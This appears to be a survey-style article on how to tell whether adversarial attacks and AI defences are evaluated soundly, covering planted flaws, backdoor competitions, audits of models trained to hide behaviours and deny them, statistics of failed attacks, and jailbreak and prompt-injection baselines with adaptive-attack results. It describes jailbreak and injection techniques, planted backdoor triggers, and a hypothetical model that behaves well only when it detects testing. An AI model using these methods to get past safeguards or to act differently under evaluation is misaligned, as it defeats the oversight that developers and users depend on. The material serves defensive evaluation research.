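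A comparison of three attacks on one defence shows how the test's difficulty affects its results. Against the real defence, robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original attack, 8.16% under a better one and 0.71% under the best. As the line moved closer to the boundary point, the test scores of the two weaker attacks fell along with the random rate, while the best attack stayed at 1.0. On an easy setting, the test would barely have separated the three attacks.

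A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be more difficult to find than the real defence's natural weaknesses, and then even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings, since overrating an attack is more dangerous than underrating it, and easing them until the attack reaches a near-perfect score. If no setting gives a near-perfect score, the attack has failed the test.

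Easing the test until the attack passes also helps the random attack, so the procedure ends by comparing the two. An attack that scores 0.97 on a setting where guessing succeeds 10% of the time has passed, but the same score shows almost nothing if the attack reaches it only when the test is so easy that guessing succeeds 90% of the time. Testers have to judge the cases in between, because the procedure only requires the attack's score to be "substantially higher" than the random rate.

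### Flawed evaluations that pass

Two of the 13 original evaluations passed the test although they were flawed. The test was too easy for one of them. The random-attack success rate stayed above 0.75 even with 9,999 inner points instead of 999, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the test needed many more.

The other evaluation used a sound attack incorrectly. It pushed each picture away from the label the classifier predicted instead of away from the correct label. If the classifier had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack pushed the picture away from "dog" and sometimes corrected the mistake. In the binarization test, the new classifier labels every starting picture correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same and the error has no effect.

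The restriction to two labels probably hides other faults in the attack. The gradient traps that Xia and colleagues described can arise only when several wrong labels share the remaining confidence. With two labels, the attack succeeds as soon as confidence in the correct label falls below 50%. An attack that often gets stuck in such traps could therefore pass the test and still make a ten-class defence look more robust than it is.

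The test also detects only attacks that are too weak. Some of the same researchers had made their attack too strong in their first report on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence. Their code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result, so the total change could far exceed the limit. The defence's designer found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished pictures and using a separate program to check them against the original pictures and the real defence. Without this check, an attack that breaks the rules would find planted examples more easily and get a better score.

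A modified defender also has to stay close to the real one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents write attacks on image defences. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten for a self-study course to be simple and easy to analyse, but only 13% of the real implementations, which were written in messy research code. The binarization test avoids most of this difference by reusing the defence's own code and changing only the readout.

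Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. Failing it is a problem only when someone claims that a defence is robust. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 and still broke their defences, and their low scores suggest that even stronger attacks exist.

### Warning signs in the attack itself

Testers can also look for faults without planting anything. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six measurements that testers take while preparing or running a gradient attack. Each points to a known kind of failure and a way to fix it.

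| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | The model's error varies by 10% or more among nearly identical pictures | Average over many random variations |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a different picture | Return the best result |
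| Incomplete optimisation | The search is still making progress in its last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The picture fools a simplified copy of the system but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the measure of error that the attack follows |

The four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks had the silent success fault. Their standard gradient attack returned the last image in the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

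Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. One had kept 48% robust accuracy against a ten-step attack. The indicators showed that the search had not finished, and with 100 steps accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence made the gradient so noisy that it triggered four of the six indicators, and repairing the attack lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. No indicator triggered on a classifier with standard adversarial training, which kept 48% robust accuracy in a sound evaluation.

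These indicators take less extra work than a planted flaw because they mostly use information from the attack that testers are already running. They also help to identify the fault, whereas the researchers who got a score of 0.04 on the binarization test had to read the evaluation code to find out what was wrong. But the indicators cover only gradient attacks and known kinds of failure, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers. The binarization test works with any kind of attack and can reveal a failure that nobody has described before.

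An indicator can also trigger when nobody has broken the defence. Pintor and colleagues examined six more classifiers from leading conferences. For each one, an unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten pictures. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not produce better attacks that lowered the accuracy.

### Test cases with known solutions for language models

The binarization test relies on continuous inputs and a readout that testers can retrain quickly. But text consists of discrete tokens, and a language model's answer can be any of a huge number of strings. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by finding weaknesses that a model already had.

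They began with two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which search for strings of up to 30 tokens that make a model produce toxic words. In the easier of two setups, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an early language model, 61% on a version of LLaMA with no safety training, and only 8% on Vicuna, a version with safety training. GBDA did worse on all three. Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find the strings that would work on it.

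The team built test cases on GPT-2. They took the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, such as one that ends in "Barack". The next word is almost always "Obama", but a few strings placed before the passage make the model produce something else, such as a closing bracket. The team tried up to a million short strings in front of each passage, recorded what came next, and chose the rarest output as the target. They set the target's frequency at about one in a million and varied the string length from 2 to 20 tokens. At least one string was therefore known to produce the target, and an attack could pass by finding that string or any other with the same effect.

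The team also gave the attacks extra room, up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed:

| Tokens allowed | Cases ARCA solved | Cases GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed almost 90% of the solutions at the original length. Yet it would have passed a positive control, because it did well against the undefended models. Both results could occur if ARCA can find common weaknesses but not rare ones. Safety training may have made Vicuna's weaknesses rarer without removing them, in which case ARCA would mostly fail whether few or many remained. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the low success rates on Vicuna do not prove it is robust.

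They found some support for this in attacks through images. Models that combine Vicuna or a similar language model with image recognition produced the toxic text every time, but the attacker could change the image without limit. The team conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too.

The test has no equivalent of the random-attack success rate. Exhaustive search solves every case, but only because the team used it to build the cases. A million random strings would hit a one-in-a-million target about 63% of the time, so it would help to know how often random guessing succeeds with the same computation as ARCA.

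Tests of this kind are still rare, and none from 2025 or 2026 seem to run current jailbreak attacks on cases with known solutions. One likely reason is that exhaustive search on larger models takes too much compute, which is why the 2023 team used only GPT-2. Many newer attacks also rely on the meaning of a long prompt or a whole conversation, and nobody can list every possible prompt or conversation.

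### Planted backdoors

Researchers can also train a weakness into a language model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which the organisers took five copies of a LLaMA-2 model and gave each a backdoor, a secret string that makes the model comply with any harmful request. They altered a quarter of the safety-training data to make sure the backdoors were strong. Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

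The five models had a combined score of 12.0 without any added string and −37.7 with the planted strings, so the organisers could place each entry between two known points. The winning team brought the score down to −33.4, covering 91% of the distance, and the third-placed team covered 65%. Random strings covered about 17% in a preliminary measurement, and three of the 12 teams fell well short of that. The planted string was not always the worst weakness, since for one model the winners found a string that shared no token with the planted one and produced more harmful answers.

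The two best teams also exploited traces left by the planting. All five models came from the same original, so the teams could compare how each represented individual tokens internally, and the tokens of a secret string stood out. Someone who attacks a single deployed model can't make this comparison. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, future methods should work without it.

Testers must also decide whether an attack has to find the planted weakness itself. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers trained 1,000 secret triggers into a model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received the target texts and had to work out the triggers. One measure, from 0 to 1, compared their strings with the real triggers, and another checked whether the strings produced the target text.

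*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many contestants scored close to 1.0 on producing the target text. But the best score for similarity to the planted triggers was about 0.17, and sentences drawn at random scored 0.14. The contestants had found unplanned triggers that worked as well as the planted ones. A tester who counted only the planted triggers would have called these attacks failures. A test of whether an attack works should count any valid solution, as in the binarization test and the GPT-2 cases.

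The closest recent work tests auditing tools, which investigators use to discover a model's hidden tendencies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

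The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The gain depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With the tool, the investigator succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on models trained with documents. On models trained with example conversations, the improvement was modest, and it largely disappeared when the developers had used the stronger training against confessions. If Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviours only with documents, the tool would have looked far more effective than it was on the other models.

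A set of planted weaknesses can also be too hard to be useful. TrojAI, a US government research programme, asks teams to build detectors that tell models with backdoors from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that detectors in the October 2024 round on language models scored below 0.6, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The programme did not analyse that round further, because results so close to guessing could not show which features of a model make its backdoor easier to detect.

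## What a failed attack proves

Finding planted flaws shows that an attack can beat a weak defender. Testers also need to know how it does against strong defenders before they can learn anything from its failures. Suppose an attack faces 50 weak chatbots and 50 strong ones, and succeeds against 90% of the weak ones and 10% of the strong ones. It fails against 5 weak chatbots and 45 strong ones, so a chatbot that survives has a 90% chance of being strong. If the attack instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, it fails against 5 of each, and a survivor is equally likely to be weak or strong, as before the test.

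### Two success rates

Kaur writes $q_1$ for the attack's success rate if the defender is weak and $q_0$ for its rate if the defender is strong. One failure then has probability $1-q_1$ against a weak defender and $1-q_0$ against a strong one. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

When an attack fails, testers multiply their earlier odds that the defender is weak by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of failure against a weak defender divided by the chance of failure against a strong one. If the ratio is 1/9, even odds become 1 to 9. Kaur counts this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds. The number of bits per failure is Kaur's measure of an attack's discrimination, which is how much its success rate differs between weak and strong defenders.

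| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Failures | Odds of a weak defender fall by a factor of | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 |

All three attacks have the same 90% success rate on a weak baseline, so that figure alone can't show what a failure is worth.

The middle row is less useful than its 2.92 bits suggest. Five failures in a row would happen about once in 100,000 series against the weak defender and once in 13,000 against the strong one. A tester who saw them should probably suspect a fault in the attack before concluding anything about the defender.

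Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them on any real attack. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, but its argument doesn't depend on its source. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on how to interpret a study in which nothing went wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo arrived at a similar principle, which she calls severe testing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises it as the principle that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. This summary involves only $q_1$, whereas the likelihood ratio also uses $q_0$.

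Errors by the judge also make it harder to tell weak defenders from strong ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which many responses were counted as successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching judges recognise about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless answers as successes. With such a judge, an attack that really succeeds 90% of the time against weak defenders and 10% against strong ones would appear to succeed 84% and 36% of the time. A recorded failure would then provide 2 bits of evidence that the defender is strong, instead of 3.17.

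### Clean runs on a fixed set of prompts

The same formula covers a benchmark that sends each of its prompts once. Here $q_1$ is the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer from an unacceptable model, and $q_0$ is the share for an acceptable one. Kaur sets $q_0$ at half of $q_1$, because developers often claim to have halved a harm rate, and calculates how many prompts must all pass before the odds shift by a given factor:

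| Harm rate of the worse model | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The shift in odds that testers need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they start from even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, they need a hundredfold shift. At a 1% harm rate, AdvBench's 520 requests are enough for a tenfold shift but not a hundredfold one.

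These numbers help interpret a clean run, but they are a poor guide to planning a test. Testers who required a clean run over 458 prompts would reject a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% about 90% of the time, because it would give at least one harmful answer.

A run with a few harmful answers can still be informative. On 520 prompts, the worse model would give about five on average and the better one between two and three. Exactly one harmful answer is therefore evidence for the better model, which is almost seven times as likely to produce that result. Even so, that one answer may be reason enough to act. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) notes that one verified case of usable help with a chemical weapon can justify restricting access, whatever the rate.

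These calculations depend heavily on the choice of $q_0$. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a coding assistant that writes insecure code in 1% of tasks if it has harmful goals and never otherwise. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it has harmful goals fall from 50:50 to less than 1 in 20,000. Under Kaur's assumption that an acceptable system also fails, at half the rate, the same tests would bring the odds down to only about 1 in 150.

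### Harms too rare to appear

When a harm is rare, a clean run, meaning a test with no harmful answers, does little to show which of two harm rates a model has. A model with a harm rate of one in 10,000 prompts has a clean run on 520 prompts 95% of the time, and a model with half that rate has one 97% of the time. A clean run therefore shifts the odds between the two rates by less than 3%. Testers can still say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of this kind is below about 0.57%, or one in 174, but a rate far below that could be unacceptable for a catastrophic harm.

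*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Sampling one answer per request also reveals little about that request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several small open models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

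Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure such rates, using a deliberately weakened copy of the model. They alter its internal signals so that harmful answers become common, sample answers from it, and correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an answer $x$ under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the weakened copy, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

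$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

An answer that the weakened copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of one thousandth. With this weighting, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Kaur's sample sizes don't rule this out, because they apply to independent trials with yes-or-no results. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk of requests that testers already have, so it won't find new jailbreaks.

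Jones and colleagues try to predict the risk from queries that nobody has sent yet. They measure how likely each test query is to draw out the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to be useful, since counting harmful responses in a test that produced none would miss the risk altogether. However, the later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

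Testers may also worry about kinds of failure they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, and the guarantee still holds. The basic method assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the tasks the system will meet in use, and an extension allows for a known difference between the two. An attacker who deliberately looks for unusual tasks doesn't fit either version well.

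### Attempts that fail together

The likelihood ratio grows quickly with $n$, so overcounting independent attempts exaggerates the evidence. If an expert sends a chatbot 100 messages and adapts each to the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Benchmark prompts overlap too, since many are variations on the same template. Kaur uses a standard but approximate correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. At a 1% harm rate, a clean run would then shift the odds by a factor of about 2 instead of 14.

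Averages also hide differences between prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a 90% probability that at least one harmful request in the JailbreakBench collection gets a safe answer less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request would almost always get an unsafe answer, even if the model is safe on average.

A shared cause of failure weakens the evidence more than overlap does. Take the attack with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose there is a 10% chance that a bug makes every attempt fail, whatever the defender. Five failures would shift the odds by a factor of 59,049 without the possible bug, but only 6.3 with it. The factor peaks at about 7.6 after two failures and drops to about 2 after twenty, because by then at least one attempt would probably have succeeded even against a strong defender, so a bug has become a likely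 explanation.

Engineers who certify conventional software know this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a program that passes every test because the test generator never produces the inputs that make the program fail. More tests of the same kind can't rule this out, so assessors need other evidence. But *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) identifies conditions in which doubts about independence barely change a cautious assessor's confidence. For attacks on AI systems, a positive control in the same session makes a shared bug less likely.

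### Success rates that change

Both $q_1$ and $q_0$ are specific to one attack procedure, including its judge and budget. NIST notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks. If a new technique raises the success rate against a defender from 10% to 80%, the earlier failures were real, but they are weak evidence of how the defender will hold up from then on. *The Illusion of Evaluation* recommends treating red-teaming results as evidence about the search testers carried out, since no finite set of tests covers everything an attacker might try.

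The defender's behaviour can change too. Kovařík and colleagues call their own coding-assistant calculation naive because it assumes that a harmful system misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in use. A system that can tell tests from use could write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards. Its $q_1$ under test would be zero, so 1,000 clean tests would be no evidence that it is safe. Some diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, using software that detected the test. Measuring $q_1$ on another model doesn't solve the problem if that model doesn't change its behaviour under test.

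### Looking for a strong reference

Testers can measure $q_1$ on an undefended model or one with a planted weakness. Measuring $q_0$ is harder, because the usual reason to believe that a defender is strong is that attacks on it have failed. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked would have looked like suitable strong references when they came out.

For small image classifiers, mathematical proof can show whether an attack failed because no adversarial example exists or because the attack missed one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a method that, for some classifiers, either found an adversarial example for each test picture or proved that none existed within the limit. On the provably safe pictures, $q_0$ is zero, and any success means that the attack exceeded the limit. On the others, testers can count how often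 an attack misses. A standard gradient attack was much more likely to miss when the smallest harmful change was close to the limit. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used proofs to find the smallest harmful change, and showed that one attack came within 12% of it on a small classifier of handwritten digits.

Carlini and colleagues note that these proofs generally cover only specific pictures and that verifying even a modest network often takes too much computation. The proofs may also fail to cover the network as it actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a digit classifier rigged to get 98.11% of pictures right at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another, and reports that leading verifiers did not account for all such differences.

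Nobody can prove a large language model robust in this way, but developers can build systems that are strong against particular attacks:

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes dangerous material from a model's training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to give away. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards. That makes them more resistant than other models, but not unbreakable.
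- *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) restricts an agent once it has read untrusted text, so that the text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. The restriction also limits what the agent can do for its user.
- *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Only leaks that the imaginary agent would not also cause count against the real one. This gives a precise standard for proofs, but testers have no such model to attack.

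An attack may fail on these systems for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary chatbot with good defences. A model that never learned some chemistry can't reveal it even if the jailbreak works, so its $q_0$ may be too low to use for a model that knows the chemistry and refuses to share it.

Testers can often manage without an exact figure for $q_0$. Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak defender ($q_1$) and 30% against the best defender available. If a truly strong defender would do at least as well as the best available, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the defender is strong by at least 7. Even if a strong defender were perfect, the factor would be only 10. An error in $q_1$ would matter more. If $q_1$ were really 80%, the factor of 7 would fall to 3.5.

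## Simple defences as the bar for new ones

Researchers have no language-model defence of proven strength to use as a baseline, so they compare new defences with simple ones. *SafeAligner* (2024) compares a new jailbreak defence with several others, including a filter for unusual text, a paraphraser and a reminder to the model. *PromptArmor* (2025) compares a defence against prompt injection with six existing ones, including delimiters and a repeated request.

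### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted simple defences from image classification and tested them against GCG, an attack whose added strings usually look like gibberish.

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. If the prompt consists of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $p$ is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it, the prompt passes when

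$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})<T$$

Jain and colleagues set the threshold $T$ at the highest value for any request in AdvBench, so a harmful request in plain English never triggers the filter. A stricter version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens. On five small chat models it caught every GCG prompt but flagged 9% of harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues consider that rate too high to reject every flagged prompt outright, and suggest passing flagged prompts to a second check.

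Jain and colleagues also attacked the filter adaptively, by making GCG search for strings that were both effective and probable. Meeting both goals was difficult. The best variant of the attack succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, and only 32% of its strings passed the windowed filter. They concluded that simple filters might hold up better for text than for images, but warned that better search methods could change this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) took a similar view and called for adaptive attacks to test it.

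Paraphrasing has a second model rewrite the prompt, in the hope that the request survives and the attack string does not. The success rates are shares of harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | GCG | GCG with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing reduced compliance with harmful requests almost to its level without the attack. It made little difference on Alpaca, because that model complied with nearly every harmful request even without the attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10% to 15%. An attacker who knows the paraphraser may get around it, since Jain and colleagues found an input that made one reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly.

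Retokenization splits words into smaller pieces than the model normally reads, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up the token combinations that an attack string depends on. It lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. However, Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that carried no attack rose from 6% to 11%, which a test of only attacked requests would have missed. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse requests in their normal tokens and refuse less reliably when the tokens change.

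### The baselines in JailbreakBench

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, provide five simple defences that researchers can attach to any language model:

- a perplexity filter
- SmoothLLM, which makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each at random, and uses a safety model to judge the answers
- Erase-and-Check, which deletes up to 20 tokens and has a safety model check the shortened versions
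- synonym substitution, which replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%
- a filter that deletes words missing from an English dictionary

They ran four attacks on undefended models and replayed the resulting prompts against the defences. Besides GCG, the attacks were PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request repeatedly, a popular hand-written prompt, and a hand-tuned prompt improved by random search. On Vicuna, *JailbreakBench* reports these shares of 100 harmful requests:

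| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| Hand-written prompt | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

Which simple defence sets the bar for a new one depends on the attack. Against GCG, the perplexity filter is the best of these defences and Erase-and-Check the worst. Against the other attacks, Erase-and-Check is clearly the best, and the filter stops almost nothing because the prompts are fluent enough to pass. Beating a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works.

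Synonym substitution did surprisingly well. It changes only about one word in twenty, yet none of the replayed attacks succeeded against it more than 24% of the time. The dictionary filter did no better than having no defence against the prompt with random search, which still succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna. Synonym substitution probably did well because the replayed prompts were fragile. An automated search tunes a prompt to the exact wording that reaches the model, and a small change can spoil it. An attacker who searched with the substitution in place might find prompts that survive it. Chao and colleagues say that replayed attacks give only a lower bound on the success rate of the best attack.

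### Marking untrusted text and repeating the task

The standard simple defences against prompt injection help the model tell its user's instructions from other text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of marking an untrusted document. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after it. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character. Encoding converts it into a code such as base64. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

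The Microsoft team tested these methods on 1,000 documents in which a simple injection told the model to reply with a single keyword. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which followed the injection about 60% of the time. Delimiters halved that rate. In a summarisation test, datamarking lowered the ASR from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to 0%. Datamarking did not affect performance on ordinary language tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at them, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for more capable models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns which symbols it uses can insert them too.

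Datamarking may work for a different reason than its designers intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version tested by Google researchers, which inserts a marker every eight characters, works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, much as retokenization does. If so, its success against one fixed injection depends partly on how that text happens to split into tokens.

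Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads it last. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) reports results for this defence on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 agent tasks and 629 attack cases. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes its own attacks and defences as relatively simple. With sandwiching, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10% on office tasks, 14% on travel bookings, 33% on banking and 52% on the messaging service Slack. Because the ASR varies about fivefold between settings, a new defence has to be compared with sandwiching on the same tasks.

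### The defender that refuses everything

Jain and colleagues came close to building a defender that refuses everything. They observed that a model trained only on harmful requests and refusals soon refuses harmless requests too. When they mixed in ordinary instructions and also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated a single token in reply to almost every prompt. They left out its robustness figures, which might well have looked excellent, because the model was unusable.

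Chao and colleagues check for defences that refuse too readily by counting refusals of 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%. A general readiness to refuse may partly explain why Llama-2 resisted three of the four attacks almost completely, but the fourth, a prompt with random search, still broke it on 90% of harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* sets a lenient limit, flagging a new defence or model if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. Chao and colleagues also recommend fuller tests of usefulness.

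Agents can also fail to complete tasks without refusing them. *AgentDyn* (2026) measures how many user tasks an agent completes with and without an attack. It describes agents that finished fewer tasks because they often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

Refusing requests at random is a stricter baseline than refusing all of them. Refusing half of all requests at random halves both the attacker's success per attempt and the defender's usefulness. A defence can tell attacks from harmless requests only if it reduces the attack's success by a larger share than it reduces useful work. For example, the perplexity filter in *JailbreakBench* cut GCG's success on Vicuna to about 4% of its original level, and similar filters let through over 90% of harmless instructions, so it was far better than random refusal. The filter did not reduce PAIR's success at all, so refusing one request in ten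 at random would have worked better against that attack.

The defender that refuses everything can also be used to check the judge. Its true ASR is zero, so every success the judge records is a false positive. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 human-labelled responses. The false positive rate was 64.2% for a simple rule-based judge and between 9.0% and 26.8% for the others.

The result of the check depends on how the refusals are worded. A fixed refusal sentence, for example, won't expose a judge that errs only when a refusal quotes the harmful request. The judge that Chao and colleagues chose had a false positive rate of 11.6% overall, but it recorded no successes when they tried the hand-written prompt on Llama-2, so its false positives probably came from other kinds of harmless answer. A judge that never records a success would also pass the check. Llama Guard had the lowest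 false positive rate of the six judges but missed 60.9% of real successes. Testers can catch missed successes by using a model that complies with everything.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The tests by Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, date from October 2025, and the paper appears at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team used four kinds of attacker against the 12 defences:

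- Gradient search: they ran GCG against one of the defences.
- Reinforcement learning: a language model proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Training over many such sessions then adjusted the model towards what had worked.
- Evolutionary search: a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- People: more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

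For each defence, the team chose the attacks most likely to work and checked the successes by hand. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. They also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, a form of training against prompt injection. Data Sentinel tries to detect injections with a hidden test, but the attacker made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection.

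The other seven defences can protect any model. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with both the benchmark's static attack and evolutionary search. The table shows the share of cases in which each attack succeeded, and the share of all 97 user tasks that the agent completed:

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
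|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions the agent takes in both runs.

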